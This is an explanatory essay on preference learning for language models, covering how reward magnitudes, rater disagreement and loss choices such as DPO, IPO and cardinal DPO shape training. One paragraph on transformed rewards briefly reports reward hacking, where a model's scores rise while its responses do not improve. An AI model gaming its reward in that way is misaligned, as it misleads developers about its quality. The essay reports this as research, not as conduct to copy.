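The loss nevertheless worked well in practice. Nishimori and colleagues used it in place of the usual DPO loss to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's responses with reference answers. On the UltraFeedback dataset, responses from the model trained with the symmetric loss won 63.3% of comparisons, against 60.3% with standard DPO. With 40% of the training labels flipped, the figures were 60.7% and 55.5%. The differences on a second dataset were smaller but in the same direction.

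So a loss that cannot recover preference strength produced a better assistant than one that can in principle. The experiment favored the first loss in one respect, because every label was equally likely to be flipped. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, a case their theory doesn't cover.

### Correct magnitudes may not be the best ones

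Even a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model may supply the wrong magnitudes for training. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their rewards differ by 2.31, so with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the slightly better response over the other by about 10. If the reference answer is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

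Wang and colleagues propose training instead on ln σ(r − r_ref), the logarithm of the probability that a response beats a reference answer with score r_ref. This preserves the order, but the better response's odds now rise by a factor of only 1.01. When they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with each kind of reward, the transformed rewards gave higher win rates for the same KL divergence from the starting model. The original rewards were also more prone to reward hacking, in which a model's scores rise without its responses getting better.

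Both sets of rewards came from the same reward model and ranked the answers to each prompt identically, so the difference must come from the magnitudes. This counts against the claim that only order matters, and also against the assumption that the useful magnitudes are the ones implied by vote shares.

Magnitudes can also affect the order when developers add rewards. Suppose response X beats its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Y beats its reference 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their summed Bradley-Terry rewards, measured from the references, are equal. After the transformation, X has the higher total, and its odds against Y rise by a factor of 1.8.

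### Accurate reward models that train slowly

The ideal model is what training would produce if it ran to completion. Razin and colleagues studied how quickly training gets there. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, training barely changes the model, even if the scores rank the responses correctly.

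Razin and colleagues measure how widely rewards are spread with reward variance, which they calculate over the responses that the language model might write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Dividing every reward by 1,000 divides the variance by a million, so this minimum time becomes 100 times longer. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a high reward to one good response.

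For their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from the dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but low-variance version of the true reward by multiplying it by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They put all rewards on a common overall scale. The accuracy in the table was measured on pairs of Pythia's own responses.

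| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on dataset responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The shrunken reward improved Pythia's responses much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models beat the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy, though these figures come from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy mattered more later, when gains from the trained reward models leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

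The experiment is weaker evidence against Sun and colleagues' claim than it appears. Their definition of order consistency also covers responses to different prompts, and shrinking the rewards on half of the prompts breaks the order across prompts. The shrinking also changes the ideal model, not just the speed of training. With the KL coefficient of 0.05 that Razin and colleagues used, a reward gap shrunk from 1 to 0.001 moves the ideal odds only a few percent from their starting values, so the KL penalty would keep Pythia near its starting point on those prompts however long training lasted. But the proof about speed doesn't depend on this setup.

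Multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change the pattern in preliminary tests. Training estimates the direction of improvement from a few sampled responses, and larger rewards also amplify the noise in that estimate.

### Useful mistakes

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, complicates both sides by showing that some ranking errors speed up training and some errors that preserve the order slow it down. In the paper's simplest setting, the push towards a response equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

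Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. Training pushes the model towards each response by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That push is 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one, about 18 times as strong. The model can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a very long time. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 prevents this, although it scores that response the same as the worst ones.

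Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore errors that are harmless under their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

Other tests also find that a reward model's ranking accuracy only loosely predicts how good the resulting assistant will be. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on its ranking benchmark produced similarly good assistants. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the assistant came from different base models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of score magnitude, since the reward models differ in many other ways, but they suggest that ranking accuracy is an incomplete measure of a reward model's quality.

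### Training on ranks alone

Developers can also discard the learned magnitudes before training. *InfAlign* (2024) describes replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response at the 90th percentile gets 0.9 whether its original score was 2 or 200. Any strictly increasing distortion of the rewards then has no effect, even if it varies from prompt to prompt, so quantiles would undo the shrinking in Razin and colleagues' experiment. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) similarly trains a model to imitate best-of-N sampling, using an objective that depends only on the ranking.

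These methods still train on magnitudes, but the developer now chooses them. With plain quantiles, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile is worth as much as moving from the 89th to the 99th, however large people think each improvement is. The choice can change what training optimizes. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that one order-preserving transformation makes ordinary training equivalent to maximizing the best reward among k responses, which suits someone who plans to generate several answers and keep one.

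The choice of transformation matters less when β is small. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a family of transformations of quantile rewards, the differences between the ideal models vanish as β approaches zero. Each ideal model then concentrates on the top-ranked responses, as best-of-N does when N is large. But a small β also weakens the penalty that keeps the model away from unfamiliar responses, where the reward model's ranking is least reliable.

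## The case that strength of preference is lost for good

A reward model can rank the answers to every prompt correctly without indicating which prompts matter most. Training rarely improves every answer, because the answers all depend on the same parameters and the KL penalty limits how far the model can move. Suppose a change would correct a dangerous answer to one question but make two other answers slightly clumsier. Whether the change is worth making depends on the size of each effect. Whitfill and Slocum argue that no number of comparisons can supply these sizes.

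### Two developers with the same data

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a question about drug doses, and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about doses and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about poems and prefers model 2. Their comparison datasets would be identical. A training algorithm that uses only the comparisons must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

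The result covers RLHF, DPO and any other method that relies on comparisons alone. Every such method gets some preferences wrong, but the proof doesn't establish how often. The proof also assumes that a developer gives the same verdict every time. On the statistical view, preference strength shows up in how often verdicts vary, so the two positions don't yet contradict each other.

The data lack a common scale across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of rewards express the same preferences over models only if you can get one from the other by multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Quantile rewards discard this scale because they spread the answers to a dose question and the answers to a poem request over the same range from 0 to 1.

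Whitfill and Slocum tracked the DPO loss on 100 held-out comparisons to show that training trades some prompts off against others. The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27% of the comparisons. Minority votes could explain much of this. In the earlier mix of pairs like P and Q, 22.5% of labels go against the majority, and even a perfect model has a higher loss on each of those labels than an untrained model.

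### Asking what an improvement is worth

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers to rank two responses, then enter the most they would happily spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a 5 on a five-point (Likert-type) scale doesn't mean five times as good as a 1. The method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler.

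Training then pulls the reward gap towards the stated amount w. If A is the better response,

loss = (r(A) − r(B) − w)²

Unlike cross-entropy with a hard target, this loss pushes the gap back down once it exceeds w. Whitfill and Slocum also put DPO's implied rewards into the formula and call the result cardinal DPO (CDPO). They prove that maximizing the learned reward always yields the most preferred model available, given accurate amounts for every pair of responses to every prompt.

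Five labelers made more than 25,000 of these judgments, on responses from Chatbot Arena and from a conversation dataset published by Anthropic. They reported that stating an amount made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer. In one pair with a high value of 6.34, the losing answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair valued at 0.13 had two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

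Labelers didn't actually pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. They also divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, so a habit of doubling every figure would do no harm, though exaggerating only the important cases or only the trivial ones would. This division also treats all labelers as caring equally strongly overall. Some of the data don't involve money, because the researchers also had labelers value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

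The amounts do contain information. A model trained on them predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons, although only the first was trained to predict amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry on the grounds that the amounts, pooled over all pairs, don't follow a logistic distribution. That argument is weaker, because the Bradley-Terry model makes an assumption only about the random variation within each pair, not about how gaps vary between pairs.

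### Training on the amounts

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge which model they preferred as a whole. DPO and CDPO each used the labelers' judgments on the separate prompts to decide how much weight to give each model. CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in just 48 cases, of which CDPO got 91.7% right and DPO 33.3%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as right if the labeler is indifferent.)

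Preference strength helped, but comparisons alone already led to the right model most of the time. Labelers who had just put a price on three differences may have added up those prices to reach their overall verdict, which would favor CDPO. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several versions of the experiment before expanding one that looked promising.

In a second experiment, a reward model served as the rater. DPO learned only from which response scored higher, while CDPO learned from the exact difference in scores. Both methods trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on pairs from UltraFeedback. CDPO's average reward was about 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after 14,000. Its advantage came mainly from pairs with medium and large score differences. This is close to a best case for cardinal feedback, because the simulated preference strengths contained no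 errors and success was also measured by rewards from a model.

The third experiment repeated the training with the human judgments. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model's implied reward was higher for the response that labelers preferred. The last row shows how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
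|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. CDPO got about as many pairs right as DPO, but it got more of the important ones right and was less accurate on style. However, both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing on substance, and both lost more than 94% of their Arena-Hard comparisons.

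The results depend heavily on β, which was 0.1 in the table. With β = 0.01, accuracy weighted by willingness to pay was 75.6% for CDPO and 47.2% for DPO. With β = 0.25, the figures were 28.2% and 22.8%. CDPO scored higher on this measure each time, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because the results vary so much and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were nearly tied.

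### Unlimited comparisons without errors

The case against comparisons doesn't depend on these experiments. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how much value a developer could lose even with perfect data. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in initial training, plus a rule for choosing which one to use on each question. Later training changes only the rule. They assume a rater who can compare the results of any two strategies on any question, never makes a mistake, and answers as many queries as the developer likes.

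The table adapts one of their examples. The model can't tell three questions apart, so it must use one strategy for all three. Strategy C is never the best, and the table gives its value under two assumptions.

| Strategy | First question | Second question | Third question | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C, if nearly as good as the best | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
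| C, if barely better than the worst | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both versions of C produce the same comparisons, because C comes second on every question in each. RLHF would choose A in both cases. As Zhao and colleagues explain, RLHF ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that here awards two points for first place and one for second. A gets four points, C three and B two. Choosing A is right if C is nearly worthless and wrong if C is nearly ideal, but no other algorithm could tell the two cases apart either, because the comparisons are identical.

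Voting theorists define distortion as the best achievable value divided by the value achieved. Choosing A, worth 2, when C is worth 2.7 gives a distortion of 1.35. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any initial model and any training algorithm, some set of values makes the distortion at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. The proof requires far more possible questions than strategies, so the model can't learn the ideal choice for each question. The result describes the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

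The argument mainly concerns tasks such as writing research reports, planning trips and creative writing, where success comes in degrees and no program can check the result. Strategies like C, which do fairly well everywhere but seldom win, fare worst. One example is backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its reasoning. If backtracking fixes one answer in ten and makes the other nine longer for no benefit, it may lose nine comparisons out of ten.

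Zhao and colleagues tested whether raters penalize backtracking by choosing two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This supports one step of the argument, but the test used only correct answers, so it left out cases where backtracking corrects a wrong answer. Human raters might also judge differently from Gemini.

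Adding random variation to the verdicts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bradley-Terry rewards are the logarithms of the strengths in the original formula, and Zhao and colleagues consider what happens if a response's value is the strength itself. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 then produce a 90–10 split in the votes, as do values of 0.09 and 0.01. The votes can be used to recover the ratio of two values on the same question, but not how large those values are. Distortion can then grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

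A small amount of cardinal feedback would help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory showing that distortion can be kept below a constant with a number of numerical ratings that grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of options. Raters might flag especially bad responses or say how strong some of their preferences are. They could also declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, but that suits only tasks where a coarse notion of success is enough.

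### When people want different things

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, start from more favorable assumptions about the votes. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A beats B) = σ(η × (u(A) − u(B)))

Here u is the user's utility, and η describes how decisive people are. With η = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time. If a single user judged each pair many times, the vote shares would determine all the differences in utility, and the distortion would be 1 (no loss). Choices that were random in this way would also distinguish the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof, because the one who cared more about doses would answer the dose question more consistently.

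Recovery fails once the votes come from a mixed population. Suppose a fifth of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and B at 0.1. With η = 5, the first group chooses A 99.3% of the time and the second chooses B 62% of the time. The overall vote is almost exactly even, although A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. If there were one response like A among many like B, nobody could identify it from the votes.

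The problem is that the logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows, so a preference ten times as strong can move the probability only four times as far from 50%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that average utility can be recovered from vote shares only if the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility. Otherwise, two populations can produce the same vote shares on a pair of responses but gain different amounts from each response.

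Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion by comparing the average utility of the trained model with that of the best permitted one. The table gives their worst-case results for large η, assuming an unlimited number of users. The limit in the last column caps the KL divergence from the starting model, which has the same effect as a suitably chosen KL penalty.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
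|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about η/2 | at least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about η and a multiple of η² | can grow exponentially with η |

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use reward scores. It looks for a model whose responses would win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other permitted model. Those other models include the one with the highest average utility, and winning at least half the votes against it limits how much lower the trained model's average utility can be. With η = 5, the worst-case distortion is 2.5, which is also the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user.

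RLHF's exponential losses arise in a rather special situation. Suppose η = 10 and there are three responses. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B almost always lose to C, but B beats it 0.025% of the time and A only 0.022%. If almost all of the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. Now suppose the starting model hardly ever writes C, and the KL limit prevents it from learning to. Training then steers the model to B over A, though B's average utility is 500 times lower. Direct comparisons between A and B would have revealed the error, since about 73% of votes would favor A.

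Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses are distributed like the starting model's. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, for a version of RLHF that restricts rewards to a fixed range. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the two distributions. If the distributions match, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant multiple of η, so it's within a constant factor of the best possible.

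If the responses in the comparison data don't match the starting model's output, then for a representative range of KL penalties the distortion grows roughly as η × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two. When no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can keep the mismatch small by having people compare responses from the model they are about to train, although public datasets often contain responses from other models.

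The reply exempts RLHF from the exponential bound but not from the η/2 floor, which comes from the data. Lowering the floor requires more information about each person. A single comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, under certain assumptions about their structure. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

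### Easy to see and important

Experiments on human choice suggest that the probability of choosing one option over another depends on how easy the two are to compare, as well as on the difference in their utility. Gölz and colleagues model it as depending only on the difference in utility, which would let one person's vote frequencies reveal how much that person values each response. The argument so far has granted that they do.

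*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked people to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. People chose it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% over the one with a different shape. The Bradley-Terry model would convert these shares into score gaps of 1.73 and 0.71, although the difference in area was the same in both comparisons.

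In the class of models that He and Natenzon study, the probability of choosing A over B is

F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) )

where F is an increasing function and d measures how different the options are in kind. A larger d makes a comparison harder and brings the split closer to 50–50. An old example concerns a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't settle the matter. Yet the child would immediately choose a bicycle with a bell over an otherwise identical one without it. The bell wins almost every time because nothing counts against it, however little the child cares about bells.

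More recent experiments support this explanation. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that comparisons are hard when each option is better in some respect, and easiest when one is at least as good in every respect. They tested this on choices between goods with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. When a problem was repeated, people were 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice if it had the strongest tradeoffs than if it had the weakest. Closeness in value between the options could not fully explain the difference. None of these choices involved chatbot answers, but two such answers often differ in accuracy, length, tone and completeness at once, so they are probably hard to compare for the same reason.

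Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except that one corrects an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone chooses the better response in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry assigns the pairs similar gaps. The gap might be smaller between a long, awkward answer that avoids a serious error and a shorter, more readable one that contains it, because some raters would prefer the shorter answer.

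This removes the apparent conflict with the statistical view. Liu and colleagues are right that enough coarse labels can recover vote shares, and if Bradley-Terry holds, the resulting reward gaps correctly predict votes. But RLHF then averages rewards over prompts, which treats a gap of 2.94 as the same amount of benefit on every prompt, and the votes alone can't justify that assumption.

Suppose 95% of raters prefer the better response in both the spelling pair and the medical pair, and the starting model is equally likely to write either response in each pair. With the correct Bradley-Terry gaps and β = 1, the ideal trained model makes the spelling mistake 5% of the time and gives the dangerous advice just as often. If the medical gap were ten times as large, to reflect the higher stakes, the dangerous advice would practically disappear, while the rate of spelling mistakes would stay the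 same.

Halving β also helps by cutting both rates to about 0.3%, but it moves the model further from its starting point on every prompt. If the model can learn to avoid both errors, a correct ranking is nearly enough. But if its capacity is too limited to avoid both, these rewards don't prioritize avoiding the medical error.

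## Whether real labels behave like random draws

The correct reward gaps for pairs P and Q, 0.41 and 2.94, come from vote shares of 60% and 95%. A reward model can learn these gaps only if the training data includes the minority's votes, which depends on how developers record verdicts. The reason raters disagree also matters, because the model has to predict disagreement on pairs it has never seen.

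### Three ways to record the same opinions

A developer can ask many people about each pair and keep every vote, ask one person per pair, or ask several people and keep only the majority's choice. The table shows how often the resulting labels favor A and the gap that minimizes cross-entropy on those labels. The rows for single votes and panels of five are averages over many similar pairs.

| Labels kept | P: labels for A | P: gap | Q: labels for A | Q: gap |
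|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 60% | 0.41 | 95% | 2.94 |
| One vote per pair | 60% | 0.41 | 95% | 2.94 |
| Majority of five voters | 68% | 0.77 | 99.9% | 6.76 |
| Majority of the whole population | 100% | no limit | 100% | no limit |

Single votes have the right average, but they help only if the model can distinguish pairs like P from pairs like Q. If it can't, it gives both kinds a gap of 1.24, which matches the overall share of 77.5%.

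Majority labels break the condition that labels must average to the true vote share. A panel of five sides with the minority 32% of the time on P, but only about once in 860 cases on Q, so both gaps come out too large. With a big enough panel, both pairs are labeled "A wins", and the labels no longer show the difference between them. If only the order matters, majority voting is an improvement, since it identifies the more popular answer to P 68% of the time instead of 60%.

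Both kinds of record are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Diverging Preferences* that earlier public preference datasets either had one annotator per pair or merged several annotations into one label. The original release of HelpSteer2, one such dataset, also left out pairs with high disagreement, which are most like P.

Single votes can also mislead if they come from a small group. Suppose ten people label an entire dataset, and each always prefers either short or long answers. If 60% of the population prefers short answers, the share among ten randomly chosen raters has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Having the same ten people label more pairs won't reduce that error.

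### When a pair carries only one answer

If every label on a pair reads "A wins", its gap g keeps growing under a pull of 1 − σ(g), or 1 / (1 + e^g). Suppose the gap starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to this pull. After t units of training, it satisfies

g + e^g = t + 1

Training takes 0.9 units to reach P's correct gap, 21 to reach Q's, and 408 to reach a gap of 6. Later, ten times as much training adds about 2.3 to the gap.

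A model flexible enough to memorize its training pairs would move P and Q along this same curve. Their gaps would depend on how long training lasted, not on what people think. Stopping early keeps both gaps small without making them differ from each other.

### How certainty weakens the KL penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that unlimited gaps undermine the KL penalty, which loses force as preferences approach certainty. The ideal model under RLHF multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). When the gap is infinite, dividing it by β changes nothing, so the ideal model never writes B, even if the developer sets β to 1,000.

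Preferences only have to look certain in the data for DPO to overfit. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen voters will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single vote is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that when the number of possible responses is huge and the dataset is small, many responses will appear once or twice and never win. DPO then pushes their probability towards zero on almost no evidence.

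RLHF and DPO share the same ideal solution, so in theory both have this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because its reward model underfits the labels. Developers regularize the reward model, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still counteract them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

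### A loss that stops at a fixed gap

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the average probability that people prefer the model's response, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. For a pair that A won, the training loss is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))², where h = ln[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − ln[π(B) / π_ref(B)]

Here h measures how far training has shifted the model towards A, and DPO's implied reward gap is β × h. Like Whitfill and Slocum's squared loss, this loss penalizes h for exceeding a target, but the target is the constant 1/(2β) instead of an amount that a labeler stated. With β = 0.1, the target is 5, so the odds of writing A stop rising once they have grown by a factor of e⁵, about 148.

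If the data include every vote and a share p favors A, the loss is lowest at h = (p − 0.5)/β. The table shows how often the ideal model writes A under each method if it starts from even odds.

| Votes for A | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (pair P) | 60% | 52% | 98% | 73% |
| 95% (pair Q) | 95% | 61% | nearly 100% | 98.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |

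IPO treats a unanimous pair almost the same as Q, so a few missing minority votes do little damage. But although IPO bounds the gap, it doesn't recover preference strength. If P and Q each have one memorized label, "A wins", both gaps end up at exactly 1/(2β).

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument only on toy problems. In one, a model chose among three options, and the data contained one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always picked the top option, whatever β was. IPO stayed close to its starting point when β was large. Training this long on three comparisons is far from normal practice, so the experiment shows what DPO converges to more than what it usually produces.

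*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can meet IPO's fixed target, with zero loss on a pair, and still rank the pair in the wrong order. If the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to write B as the preferred response A, and training shifts the odds toward A by a factor of 148, the model is still almost seven times as likely to write B.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) has the language model learn from a family of explicit reward models. This made training more robust to shifts in the preference annotations, which fits the argument that a separate reward model offers protection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) still uses IPO's squared loss in one version of its method, and gives DPO's unbounded implicit reward as a reason.

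### Why raters disagree

Minority votes are common, and they would keep the gaps finite if developers retained them. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets of human judgments. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people graded each response in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

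The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Raters split over two responses, one of 356 words and the other of 53, to a prompt asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The percentages are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately with each other when assigning causes.

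Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, whereas standard reward modeling treats it as noise. That doesn't by itself refute the statistical view, because labels from randomly chosen raters still average to the population's vote share. But it changes what that share means. A 60–40 split over the necklace answers indicates how many people like short answers, and everyone may still think one answer is much better than the other.

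### What reward models make of contested pairs

To see whether reward models reflect these splits, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version was trained on majority labels and the other on every vote as a separate example. The table shows the average probability each model gave to whichever response it scored higher, on pairs held out of training.

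| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters see a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters disagree | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters disagree strongly | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

Keeping every vote made the models less confident, as the statistical view predicts. But on MultiPref their confidence fell on all pairs, and they still treated contested pairs almost exactly like agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 they were slightly less confident about contested pairs than about agreed ones. The models were better at recognizing ties, perhaps because two equally good answers often look alike, while a long answer and a short one look very different however people vote.

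Four votes sort pairs only roughly, but that can't explain the result. A pair like P gets a unanimous panel 16% of the time, and one like Q gets at least one dissenter 19% of the time. Still, in an even mix of such pairs, a model that knew the true vote shares would average 89% on the unanimous pairs and 66% on the others. The groups in the experiment are small, from 69 to 298 pairs, but a difference that large should still have been visible.

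Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the size of the reward gap identifies contested pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a contested pair has a smaller gap than an agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, and two much larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400.

Another kind of reward model, which predicts a mean and a spread for each response instead of a single score, did better. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred response. So the text of the responses contains some information about disagreement, though the signal is fairly weak. The new model was also trained on ties and on the difference between slight and significant preferences, so the predicted spread may not account for all of the improvement.

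Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't recover the minority's judgments. The model that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed (73.8%) as in pairs where they agreed (73.1%).

### Context that nobody recorded

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more general problem. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or mood, or the instructions the rater received.

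Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. If 80% of users prefer the alternative to an answer about the grant, the reward model scores the grant answer 1.39 lower, although the information may matter enormously to the other 20%.

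With more than two responses, the fitted scores rank them by average win rate, which is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for data in which every pair of responses appears equally often. At the best fit, the loss has zero slope in every score, so each response's predicted win rates against the others have the same total as its actual win rates. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its total, and therefore its actual average win rate, must also be higher.

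Suppose an adviser has three possible answers, about essays, grants or deadlines. Of the students, 60% rank them in that order, and the other 40% rank them grants, deadlines, essays.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 60% against grants, 60% against deadlines | 60% |
| Grants | 40% against essays, 100% against deadlines | 70% |
| Deadlines | 40% against essays, 0% against grants | 20% |

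The reward model scores the grant answer highest and predicts that 58% of students prefer it to the essay answer, but only 40% do. Without the deadlines answer, the model would score the essay answer highest. So an answer that no student ranks first determines which of the other two the chatbot learns to favor. The same rule explains why B scored higher in the earlier example, even though A narrowly beat both rivals. B's average win rate was 70%, and A's was 55%.

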